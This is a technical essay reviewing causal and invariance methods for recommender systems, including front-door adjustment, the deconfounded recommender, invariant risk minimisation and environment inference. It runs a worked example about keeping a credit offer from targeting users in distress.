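In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo argue that ordinary engineering introduces confounding into recommenders, even though a platform can record everything its system used to choose an item. Their main example is a team that adds a feature to its recommender and later drops it. The first model without the feature learns from a log in which the feature still determined what people saw. The dropped feature is now a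 confounder, so the new model recommends the wrong items.

In their simulation, the click rate fell the day after the team dropped the feature. It recovered a day later because each model trained only on the previous day's log, which the feature no longer influenced.

A platform that stops using the hour to achieve independence would make the same mistake. Suppose the credit offer breaks even at a 7% acceptance rate, and an independent system should therefore show it to no one. The old system showed it only late at night, when 9.1% of users accepted it. A new model trained on this log without the hour estimates a 9.1% acceptance rate for all users, so it shows everyone the offer. The estimate falls to the correct 6.4%, below break-even, only when the platform also has data from daytime users.

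The platform can avoid this by keeping the hour in the training data and averaging over it afterwards. If a is the item shown, x₁ a feature the new system will use and x₂ the dropped feature, the correct click rate is

P(click | do(a), x₁) = Σ P(click | a, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | x₁),

where the sum runs over the values of x₂. With acceptances in place of clicks, the credit offer gives 0.38 × 9.1% + 0.62 × 4.8% = 6.4%. This works only if the old system sometimes showed the offer by day, for example by choosing a few items at random. It also means that a company should not delete a mood proxy from its training data on the day it stops using it for decisions.

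Comparing the old and new systems side by side can prolong the confounding. If both train on a shared log, the old system keeps influencing what the new one learns for as long as the trial runs. A company could then conclude that ignoring mood is bad for business when the trial is at fault. Merkov and colleagues found that training each system on its own log fixed this but left each with less data. Their simulations show how the mistake happens, but not how often companies make it.

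### Front-door adjustment

Averaging over a confounder requires a record of it, and front-door adjustment is designed for cases without one. It estimates the effect of the cause on a mediator and the effect of the mediator on the outcome, then combines the two. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding Effects for Causal Recommendation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to recommenders. In one of its examples, good quality raises both a product's price and its ratings, but the platform has no measure of quality. A model trained on the ratings then recommends expensive products too often.

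Their main mediator is the click, which comes before a purchase or a "like". They also treat the match between a user's features and an item's features as a mediator. With u for the user's features, i for the item's features and m for the mediators, their estimate is

P(like | u, do(i)) = Σₘ P(m | u, i) Σᵢ′ P(like | u, i′, m) P(i′).

The first factor is how often such users click on the item. The inner sum is how often a click leads to a like, averaged over all items i′. This averaging keeps the hidden quality behind one item's price from distorting the result.

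The method requires that an item affect likes only through the recorded mediators, such as clicks, and that the hidden confounder not directly affect those mediators. Zhu and colleagues concede that the method cannot handle some hidden mediators, but they expect these to matter little in personalised systems. The second requirement looks doubtful for clicks in another of their examples, the COVID-19 pandemic, which produced more videos with face masks and drew more attention to videos about the epidemic. That attention would presumably have affected clicks as well.

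On data from two video apps and a shopping site, the method beat six alternatives on 11 of 12 measures. For the shopping site, its top 100 recommendations contained an average of 5.2% of the items a user later bought, compared with 4.4% for the best alternatives. This gain is in predicting purchases, and a purchase made in distress still counts as a success.

Mood does not meet the requirement about clicks. Suppose 40% of distressed users click on the credit offer and 30% of those accept it, while 20% of calm users click and 20% of those accept. The overall acceptance rates are again 12% and 4%. The log comes from the system that showed the offer late at night, so it covers 240 distressed and 140 calm users.

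| | From the log | If everybody saw the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who click | 32.6% | 26.0% |
| Clickers who accept | 27.7% | 24.6% |
| Users who accept | 9.1% | 6.4% |

If the model leaves out the hour, front-door adjustment multiplies the two rates from the log and returns 9.1%, the same wrong answer as before. Averaging over other items does not help when the log contains a single offer, and even with more offers it would not separate the effect of a click from the effect of the mood that led to it.

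Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out user-side confounders, partly because they thought these were unlikely to change how a system ranks items for any one user. But mood can change that ranking, since a sad listener may prefer a quiet song to the upbeat one they usually choose.

Even a successful adjustment would not make decisions independent of mood, because the estimate still depends on the user's features u. If these include the hour, the correct acceptance rate for a late-night user is 9.1%, and the system shows that user the credit offer. Removing confounding makes the estimate of what a person will accept more accurate, but the company is concerned that some accurate estimates reflect distress.

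### The deconfounded recommender

Another approach is to reconstruct the hidden confounder from users' behaviour. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes a film enthusiast who mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary recommender gives the dramas little weight because she has seen so few. The deconfounded recommender accounts for how unlikely she was to come across them, and recommends more Korean dramas.

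The method has two stages:

- Exposure model: aᵤᵢ ~ Poisson(πᵤ · λᵢ). It predicts from a few numbers per user (πᵤ) and per film (λᵢ) which films each user has seen. Its prediction, âᵤᵢ, serves as a substitute for the hidden confounder.
- Rating model: yᵤᵢ = θᵤ · βᵢ + γᵤâᵤᵢ + noise. It explains the rating of a film the user has seen by the user's taste (θᵤ), the film's attributes (βᵢ) and the substitute.

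The idea is that a factor influencing many viewing choices leaves a pattern in those choices. The supporting theorem assumes that no confounder affects exposure to only one item, and that the number of items grows without limit.

Wang and colleagues had unusually good test data, because 5,400 Yahoo users had rated ten songs chosen at random instead of songs they picked themselves. With a standard rating model, the mean squared error fell from 1.963 to 1.768 on these ratings and from 1.422 to 1.341 on a smaller dataset of coat ratings.

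The theory has proved harder to defend. In *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) disputed the central claim that a variable explaining why users' choices go together must capture all confounders of this kind. In essence, one counterexample has users decide by separate coin tosses whether to watch each of two films, and the rating they would give is high exactly when they have watched one film but not the other. The choices show no pattern for an exposure model to explain, and neither choice alone predicts the rating, but the two together determine it.

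Wang and Blei (2020) replied in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* that the counterexamples violate the method's assumptions. They refined one of these assumptions to state that a user's choices must determine the substitute exactly. They added that the method is "not a turnkey solution" and rests on assumptions that nobody can check. In an update, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the clarified assumptions are enough to control for confounding, but objected that some of the original theorems then fail. Those theorems compare users with the same choices but different values of the substitute, and no such users can exist under the refined assumption.

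*Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) had already pointed out that the method cannot determine causal effects without further restrictions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders*, give an example in which the substitute is known perfectly. Half of all users have a hidden trait, but only 20% of users with a certain viewing history have it. Of the users with that history, 60% like a film, but the data do not show how many of those who like it have the trait. By the paper's formula, the share of all users who would like the film could be anywhere from 37.5% to 75% (the paper prints 33% to 78%), and more data of the same kind would not narrow the range. Zhang and colleagues also criticise front-door methods because mediators that meet the requirements are hard to find in recommendation data.

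Grimmer, Knox and Stewart proved in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020) that the method needs each confounder to affect infinitely many choices. They also proved that, under this condition, an ordinary regression that ignores the confounder works just as well. They repeated every earlier analysis with available data and found no consistent advantage for the method. In a study of film earnings, the method attributed $15.5 billion of revenue to cameos by the comic-book writer Stan Lee. Adjusting for each film's budget, a confounder that is easy to look up, gave much more plausible results.

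This method is poorly suited to mood. The recommender calculates one πᵤ from a user's whole history, while a mood may last an evening and affect only a handful of choices. πᵤ might capture a long depression that changed hundreds of choices, but not one bad night. Mood may also affect exposure to a single item, as when a system times only the credit offer for late at night, and the theorem excludes such cases. The substitute also stays in the final prediction through the term γᵤâᵤᵢ, so a recommender that captured someone's depression would keep using it to choose what they see.

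Other methods try to limit the damage from a hidden confounder without reconstructing it. The Robust Deconfounder, which *PUID* (2026) describes as representative, assumes that a hidden factor can change a user's chance of seeing an item only within set bounds, and trains the recommender for the worst case within them. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) cautions that the results of these methods depend on how good such assumptions are. In the running example, a platform that ignored the hour would estimate that every user had a 38% chance of seeing the credit offer. The true chance was 80% for distressed users and 20% for calm ones, so the bounds would have to run from about half the estimate to more than twice it. Without mood labels, the platform cannot tell that it needs bounds this wide.

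## Invariance across environments

Adversarial training needs mood labels, which hardly any platform has, whereas invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only a record of the environment each session came from. An environment is a part of the data collected under distinct conditions, such as one season or one country. A platform can usually get this record from the date or the account, and some methods infer environments when no record exists. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method to stop models from relying on features that predict the outcome well in some conditions and badly in others.

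"Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) opens with the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% of those in another, then grass predicts "cow" in both countries but not equally well, while the shape of the animal predicts it equally well in both. IRM keeps only features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, so it should keep the shape and drop the grass. A company that wants to stop mood-based targeting would hope that the relation between late-night browsing and the outcome also varies across environments, so that IRM drops late-night browsing too.

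### The objective and an example

The model again has an encoder, here written Φ, and a classifier w that makes the prediction from the representation. Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. IRM solves this problem:

- Minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
- subject to the condition that, in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

Ordinary training minimises the same sum without the condition. The condition means that, with the representation fixed, retraining the classifier on any one environment would not improve it there. For the usual loss and an unrestricted classifier, Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes the condition as Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), which means that once the representation Φ(X) is known, the environment E gives no further information about the outcome Y. This is the calibration condition with the environment in place of mood,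 and it does not require decisions to be independent of mood.

The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ outputs the prediction and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient is zero if slightly rescaling every prediction would not improve the fit in environment e. The parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty.

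Suppose the log in the running example covers holiday weeks and working weeks. In holiday weeks, all the earlier figures hold, and half the users in each mood again have a bill due. Working weeks differ only in that calm users browse late in 10% of sessions instead of 20%, because they have to get up for work.

| Would accept the credit offer | Holiday weeks | Working weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night users | 9.1% | 10.2% |
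| Other users | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Users with a bill due | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Users without a bill due | 3.4% | 3.4% |

A model trained in the ordinary way on all the weeks together uses both the hour and the bill, as the model without an adversary did. IRM keeps the bill but drops the hour, because the hour's relation to acceptance differs between the two kinds of week. The offer then reaches half of the users in each mood, as it did with an adversary, but without anyone having to label moods. IRM also drops the hour from the playlist model, so if the hour was that model's only feature, nobody gets the playlist, as happened under independence.

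Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 17.1% on the test images, and one trained with IRM scored 66.9%. A model given the images in grey scored 73.0%.

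### What could serve as an environment for mood

Environments help only if the relation that the company wants to remove differs between them. Two random halves of a log don't help because they follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting data by an arbitrary variable can create misleading correlations and destroy the stable relation. A platform that separated users who later cancelled from those who did not would have this problem, because cancelling depends partly on what users had accepted.

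Pay-day weeks are easy to identify, but they change how much money people have. A bill may push fewer people into borrowing when their wages have just arrived, so IRM could discard bills as a predictor even though the company wants to keep them. Seasons change the link between time of day and mood, since calm people stay up later when evenings are light, but they also bring holidays and Christmas shopping. A product change, such as ending late-evening notifications, may be most suitable because it can alter when people browse without altering why they borrow. The company would still have to check that the change did not also affect who saw the offer.

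Exam periods could make the problem worse. Suppose they raise the share of distressed sessions from 30% to 50% and change nothing else. Acceptance of credit rises from 9.1% to 10.4% among late-night users, from 9.4% to 11% among users with a bill due, and from 6.4% to 8% overall. The hour, the bill and the overall average therefore all fail the test as predictors. Acceptance stays at 12% in distressed sessions and 4% in the rest. If the log contained enough behaviour to infer distress, the stable solution would be to infer it as accurately as possible.

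### How many environments it takes

With too few environments, unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose the log also records deleted posts, which occur in 80% of distressed sessions in all weeks. Among calm sessions, they occur in 10% in holiday weeks and 20% in working weeks, the reverse of the pattern for late-night browsing. Each sign alone fails the test, but the number of signs in a session passes it if the two are independent given mood. In both kinds of week, 11.5% of users with two signs accept credit, compared with 6.8% of those with one and 4.2% of those with none. A model that uses only these signs shows the offer to everyone with at least one, which includes 96% of distressed users and 28% of calm ones. A third environment in which each sign appeared in 20% of calm sessions would reveal that the combination is unstable.

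Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the outcome, and others, the environmental features, have a relation that varies between environments. If the record is a linear mixture of all these features, the best solution to the IRM problem does not use the environmental ones only if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some predictor satisfies IRM's condition, uses environmental features and has a lower loss than the predictor IRM is meant to find. A platform that logs a hundred signs of mood might therefore need more than a hundred environments. Twelve pay-days a year would not count as twelve environments if they all changed behaviour in the same way.

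Their result for non-linear models is more discouraging. They construct a predictor that behaves correctly on almost all the training data and incurs almost no penalty, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in environments that differ enough from the training environments. Training environments that covered every likely condition would prevent this, but then ordinary training should do about as well. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that a truly invariant predictor may also not look invariant in a finite sample.

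Lopez-Paz, who helped invent IRM, now writes that the evidence that it outperforms ordinary training "was limited". Results are more favourable in experiments with a single shortcut, for which two environments can be enough. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers in nine such set-ups, and IRM beat ordinary training in all nine when the shortcut reversed at test time.

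Three of Grunenwald and colleagues' set-ups closely resemble the problem with mood. A hidden cause affected the outcome in the same way in every environment. A token inserted in the text indicated that cause, but it was wrong in 1% of cases in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test data it was always wrong. IRM raised test accuracy from 50% to 64% on book reviews, from 24% to 70% on news and from 62% to 69% on film plots. On data like the training data, it lowered accuracy by between 2 and 12 percentage points. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite earlier work in which IRM helped more when researchers built environments to differ in a known bias, and little when the environments were existing genres of text, which are the closer comparison for pay-day weeks.

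### How different the environments must be

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the difference between environments with a separation parameter, γ. For sessions with the same invariant features, they average each spurious feature within each environment and find the largest gap between environments. γ is the root mean square of that gap over all sessions. In the holiday example with the hour and the bill, γ is 0.07, because 38% of users browse late in holiday weeks and 31% in working weeks, whether or not they have a bill due.

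The main statistical results are proved for a linear model with normally distributed noise, in which each spurious feature is a multiple of the outcome plus noise and only the multiple varies between environments. If the multiples are the same everywhere, γ is zero and nobody can identify the invariant features, however much data they have. A platform would have this problem if its holiday and working weeks looked identical, because the hour's relationship to the outcome would appear as stable as the bill's.

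If γ is above zero, the number of samples needed from each environment is

n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E|γ²),

where d is the number of features, k the number of independent directions among them that are invariant, |E| the number of environments and C a constant. With fewer than half this number, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. Halving γ quadruples the data needed, so a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones. The formula also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, not only in the one that γ picks out. One condition that guarantees identification needs at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious directions, which agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues.

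Even with enough data, the problem may not be solvable in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a moderate number of samples, but takes exponential time. They prove that any fast algorithm for finding it could also pick out a few jointly predictive features from a great many, a problem they assume no fast algorithm can solve. Related problems are widely believed to be hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from those problems. Their result also depends heavily on the assumption, because their construction takes the hard problem and adds one feature that varies between environments. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the predictive features at all, and having several environments does not remove it.

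*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the more standard assumption that P ≠ NP. Deciding whether any non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard even for linear relations and two environments, so under that assumption no fast algorithm can do it in every case. Both results concern worst cases. Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of structure that make the problem easy, such as spurious features whose correlation with the outcome visibly shifts.

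In simulations with 20 features, of which 4 were invariant, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. There were only 4,845 sets of four to try, whereas choosing 10 features from 1,000 would give more than 10²³ sets. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as much data increased that share from 70% to 100%.

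They also tested coloured digits, celebrity photographs (predicting blond hair, with gender as the shortcut) and bird photographs (predicting the type of bird, with the background as the shortcut). The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst group, first with low and then with high diversity. Group DRO trains a model to improve on its worst group and requires group labels, which here would be mood labels.

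| Worst-group accuracy, low → high diversity | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% | not tested |
| Celebrities | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% | 85% → 91% |
| Birds | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% | 79% → 87% |

These figures support the theory less clearly than the simulations do. For the photographs, "high diversity" meant removing the bias that the environments shared. This also left the models less of a shortcut to learn, and ordinary training improved more than IRM. For the digits, low diversity meant γ = 0, where IRM has no differences between environments to learn from. It still beat ordinary training by 7 points, so something other than detecting unstable relations must explain that gain.

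### Unstable relations and illegitimate ones

Even with unlimited environments, data and computing power, IRM would remove relations because they are unstable, and a company's objection to using distress has nothing to do with stability. If distressed people accept the credit offer at 12% in every environment and calm people at 4%, distress is an invariant feature and IRM keeps it. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. A lender can expect distressed people to keep borrowing, so the correlation between distress and borrowing is not spurious in this sense.

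In the holiday example, IRM removed the hour because it was an unreliable sign of distress. IRM would have kept a sign that worked equally well all year, and that sign would have exposed distressed users more. The method can also remove relations that nobody objects to. If half of distressed users wanted the playlist in winter but only 30% in summer, IRM would treat the relation between distress and wanting quiet music as unstable, even though the winter listeners might be just as glad to have it.

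A stricter definition of invariance does not help. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, point out that a feature can have a stable association with the outcome without being one of its causes, and they design their method to exclude such features. Distress would also pass their test, because in the running example it causes people to accept credit.

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) apply IRM to recommenders in *User Invariant Preference Learning for Multi-Behavior Recommendation*. They treat kinds of behaviour, such as clicking and buying, as environments, and what these have in common as the user's intrinsic interest. They class emotional states and seasons as outside influences that add noise. Their method predicted users' behaviour better than existing methods on four datasets. But if distress makes people both click on credit offers and accept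 them, its effect is common to both behaviours and would count as intrinsic interest.

The moods themselves could also serve as environments, much as Arjovsky and colleagues suggest using social groups to make predictions fairer. This would again require mood labels, and it could backfire. Users with a bill due accept credit 15% of the time when distressed and 7% when calm, so having a bill due would fail the invariance test. A representation that revealed each user's mood perfectly would pass, because none of its values would occur in both environments, leaving nothing to compare.

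Defenders of IRM can reply that a company may choose environments in which the exploitable relation varies and the legitimate one does not. For example, it could show some users the full cost of the credit and make them wait an hour before accepting. Suppose distressed users who have to wait accept no more often than calm ones. The time of day then predicts acceptance of credit only where there is no wait, so IRM drops it from the credit model. The playlist has no waiting period, so its relation to the time of day stays the same and the playlist model can keep using that feature.

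This reply is sound but incomplete, because such an environment does not quite fit IRM's theory. The wait changes how the outcome depends on its causes. It lowers acceptance from 9.4% to 7% among users with a bill due and from 3.4% to 1% among the others, so having a bill due would fail the test too. The company could avoid this by allowing each environment its own average and requiring only the six-point difference between the two groups to be stable.

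The company would also have to know beforehand which relation was exploitative and what would change that relation alone. Making borrowers wait an hour might prevent a lapse of judgement, but it might also turn away someone with a sound reason to borrow that evening, and the company could not tell from the log which had happened. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosophers Federica Russo, who says there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments, and James Woodward, who says that calling a relation invariant is incomplete without specifying the changes under which it holds. For mood, choosing those changes requires the same judgement about preference and vulnerability that the company had hoped to leave to the method.

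A company that had made this judgement and introduced the wait would not need IRM. It could train the credit model only on users who had to wait, among whom distress no longer raises acceptance. The model would then predict 7% for users with a bill due and 1% for everyone else, at any hour.

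## Learning without mood labels

A company can drop the hour of day from its credit model because the hour's link to acceptance varies between weeks, but this doesn't show that late-night browsing was ever a sign of distress. Without mood labels, the company has only its log, and explanations with and without mood can predict exactly the same log. Collecting more sessions would therefore not show which explanation is right.

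### Five unknowns and three numbers

Five rates describe the credit offer in the running example: the share of sessions that are distressed, the shares of distressed and calm users who browse late, and the shares of each who would accept. Suppose the platform shows the offer to everybody long enough to learn exactly how often each combination of hour and response occurs. Late-night users who accept make up 3.44% of sessions, and late-night users who refuse make up 34.56%. At other times the shares are 2.96% and 59.04%. Because these four shares add up to 100%, they give only three independent equations for the five unknown rates, and infinitely many sets of rates fit.

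In each of the following three, a hidden group browses late more often than other users and accepts credit more often. Within the group, the hour makes no difference to acceptance.

| | Distress, original rates | Distress, other rates | Night work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden group's share of sessions | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Group browsing late | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Others browsing late | 20% | 10% | 24% |
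| Group accepting credit | 12% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Others accepting credit | 4% | 4% | 4.6% |

The last column does not involve mood. Night workers may want credit because their pay is irregular, and they browse late because that is when they are awake. All three columns produce exactly the four shares above.

The right policy for the company depends on which column is true. If distress explains the pattern, showing the offer late at night reaches 80% of distressed users and either 20% or 10% of calm ones. If night work explains it and has nothing to do with mood, the same rule reaches 38% of both groups, so it is already independent of mood. But an algorithm that receives only hours and responses must return the same model in every case.

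### One log, two opposite causes

The same problem affects attempts to infer the environments that IRM needs. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved that learning which features are invariant is impossible when the environments are unrecorded, unless there is some further assumption or information. Their example has two yes-or-no features and an outcome. In our setting, let the outcome be whether a user plays a quiet playlist, which half of users do, and let the features be saved quiet songs, as the taste signal, and late-night browsing, as the distress signal. A signal matches the outcome if both are present or both are absent.

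| | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Both signals match the outcome | 63.75% |
| Only the taste signal matches | 11.25% |
| Only the distress signal matches | 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% |

The taste signal therefore matches in 75% of sessions and the distress signal in 85%. Two causal stories produce this table:

- Taste leads people to play the playlist, and the taste signal matches in 75% of sessions everywhere. Playing it keeps people up late, so the distress signal matches in 80% of sessions in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
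- Distress leads people to play the playlist, and the distress signal matches in 85% of sessions everywhere. Playing it leads people to save quiet songs, so the taste signal matches in 80% of sessions in one half of the data and 70% in the other.

If the platform knew which half each session came from, IRM would identify taste as the stable signal in the first story and distress in the second. Once the halves are mixed, the two stories give identical data. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any mixture in which the unstable features are related to the outcome, the same data can be generated by another process in which at least one of those features is invariant.

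They also tested EIIL, a method that infers environments. It first trains an ordinary model, uses that model to sort the data into environments, and then looks for features that are stable across them. One test used the coloured digits from the original IRM experiments, in which shape is the stable feature. The other used a version of that dataset with the roles reversed, so that colour is stable and shape is not. In both, colour matched the label in 85% of training images and shape in 75%.

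| Test accuracy | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, environments inferred | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, environments known | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matched IRM on the first dataset without being told the environments. It failed on the second, mirror dataset because it again relied on shape, which was now the unstable feature. The method works if the ordinary model has learned mainly the unstable feature, but in the mirror dataset the ordinary model had learned the stable one. A company using EIIL to prevent mood-based targeting would need to know beforehand that its ordinary model relied mostly on distress.

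Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, reached the same impossibility result for data such as molecules. To avoid it, they assume that the stable and unstable parts never predict the label equally well, and that the stronger of the two is the same in every environment. They write that this resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*. The assumption alone cannot resolve it, because the distress signal matches more often than the taste signal in every half of the data, so both stories above satisfy the assumption. Their method also needs an assistant model that is sensitive to changes of environment, and choosing one raises the question of which signal is unstable again.

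If a model stored mood in one number and taste in another, engineers could remove mood by deleting the first number. Researchers call this separation disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it can't be guaranteed from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. Suppose mood and taste are independent and follow the same bell curve. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, are then also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model that stores the sum and difference fits the data as well as one that stores mood and taste, but deleting either number would remove half of mood and half of taste. The theorem shows that such mixtures exist for any independent factors with a smooth enough distribution.

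The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. Random starting values and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Structure in real data may help, but as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains, the model must then favour particular solutions, and those solutions must be right for the data. The usual preference for independent factors is wrong for mood and taste if something such as a new baby affects both.

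### Recommenders that infer their own environments

Recommender researchers have nevertheless built systems that infer environments from behaviour. The best known is InvPref, from 2022, which *Invariant Debiasing Learning for Recommendation via Biased Imputation* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests. InvPref gives each user and item two vectors, one for stable preferences and one for preferences that vary with the environment. During training, it repeatedly assigns each interaction to the environment in which its current predictions fit best. It also uses adversarial training, with the inferred environments in place of mood labels, to remove information about the environment from the stable vectors. It then uses only the stable vectors to make recommendations.

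Bai and colleagues ran InvPref 20 times on a dataset of song ratings, changing only the random starting values, and its accuracy varied markedly. They attribute this to the information lost when InvPref discards the variable preferences, which in some cases predicted unbiased ratings better than the stable ones did. Another possible reason is that many divisions into stable and variable preferences fit the log equally well, so the starting values determine which one a run finds. Their remedy is to train a smaller model on both kinds of preference. That may improve accuracy, but it would also bring back any influence of mood that InvPref had removed.

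InvPref would have difficulty with a user who has a new baby. The environment that best explains the parent's behaviour may be "nights with a newborn", which combines low mood with a taste for quiet songs. If InvPref assigns both to the variable part of the parent's preferences, the system stops recommending quiet songs, but if it assigns both to the stable part, the system continues to respond to the parent's low mood.

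Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* that this ambiguity, which they call preference entanglement, persists however much data a recommender has. If a model separates stable from environment-sensitive preferences, mixing some of the sensitive part into the "stable" part and adjusting the final step to undo the mixing leaves its predictions unchanged.

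Their own system, CILER, removes the ambiguity by adding assumptions. The hidden environment must depend on recorded facts about the user through a known family of distributions and affect preferences through a polynomial of limited degree. The recorded facts must also vary in enough ways, and different preferences must lead to different patterns of choice. Under these conditions, the data determine the environment-sensitive preferences up to their order and scale.

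In simulations where the true values were known, variation in the recorded facts mattered, as the theory predicts. Shuffling the facts among users raised the error in the estimated environment from 0.27 to 0.44, and giving every user the same facts raised it to 1.08. Even when the facts varied enough, CILER recovered the true factors only partially. The average correlation between true and estimated factors was 0.64, compared with 0.55 when the facts varied too little. Under changed conditions, CILER ranked items better than 13 other recommenders on all 12 measures, by up to 25.6%.

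However, better rankings are not evidence that the environments CILER infers correspond to mood. CILER also keeps the influence of those environments, because it averages its predictions over the ones a user is likely to be in. If the recorded facts included the hour and the environment were mood, the average for a late-night user would again be 9.1%, and the user would get the credit offer. A company could instead discard the environment-sensitive part, but that part is unlabeled. If the data included night workers, it could just as well represent shift patterns and the tastes that go with them.

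### A third sign of mood

If the platform logs another sign of mood, such as deleted posts, the data provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. The seven unknowns are the share of distressed sessions and the rates of browsing late, deleting a post and accepting credit, each of which has one value for distressed sessions and another for the rest. Three yes-or-no records can combine in eight ways, and the shares of those combinations give seven independent numbers because they must sum to one.

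Having as many numbers as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman with three hidden groups and four yes-or-no signs. It has 14 unknowns and 15 numbers, yet infinitely many solutions fit. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal, on which their paper builds, gives a unique answer for two groups and three signs, except that it doesn't determine which group to call "distressed". The theorem applies if the signs are independent of one another among people in the same mood, each sign differs in frequency between the moods, and there really are two groups.

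Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a simple formula for signs that are equally reliable in both moods. They work on weak supervision, which trains models on labels produced by several rough rules instead of by people. Let a be the share of sessions in which a sign is right about mood minus the share in which it is wrong. Let E be the share in which two signs agree minus the share in which they disagree. If the signs err independently, then E₁₂ = a₁a₂, and with three signs

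|a₁| = √(E₁₂E₁₃ / E₂₃).

Suppose late-night browsing and deleted posts are each right about mood in 80% of sessions, and skipping upbeat songs is right in 70%. The first two agree in 68% of sessions, so E₁₂ = 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Each of them agrees with skipping in 62%, so E₁₃ and E₂₃ are both 0.24. For late-night browsing, the formula gives √(0.36 × 0.24 / 0.24) = 0.6, which corresponds to being right in 80% of sessions. This calculation uses only the agreement rates, so users don't have to report their moods. The formula gives only the size of a, not whether it is positive or negative, so Fu and colleagues also assume that the signs of mood are better than chance on average.

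This can rule out some rival explanations. If night workers delete no more posts than other people, night work cannot explain why late-night browsers delete more. But if night work also made people delete posts, the formula would fit night workers just as well, and the company would call them distressed.

The independence assumption fails when mood and taste share a cause, such as having a baby. New parents are awake at night and may skip upbeat songs whatever their mood. Suppose this raises the agreement between those two signs from 62% to 68% and changes nothing else. The formula's estimate of how often each sign is right then rises from 80% to 87% of sessions for the hour and from 70% to 74% for skipping, but falls from 80% to 74% for deleted posts. The estimated "mood" now partly reflects having a baby. With three signs, the platform could not detect the error, because the wrong rates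 fit as well as the right ones. A fourth sign would give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so a poor fit could reveal the problem. But the model could still fit well when the group it calls a mood is really something else.

### The date and other auxiliary records

Lin and colleagues' own remedy uses auxiliary records such as time or location. Their method, also called ZIN, learns to divide the data into environments by these records. It looks for the division across which the model's features appear least stable, while the model looks for features that stay stable even so. They prove that two conditions are sufficient, under some technical assumptions, and that the method fails without either:

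- Once the stable features are known, the auxiliary record gives no further information about the outcome.
- For every unstable feature, some division by the auxiliary record shows that its relation to the outcome changes.

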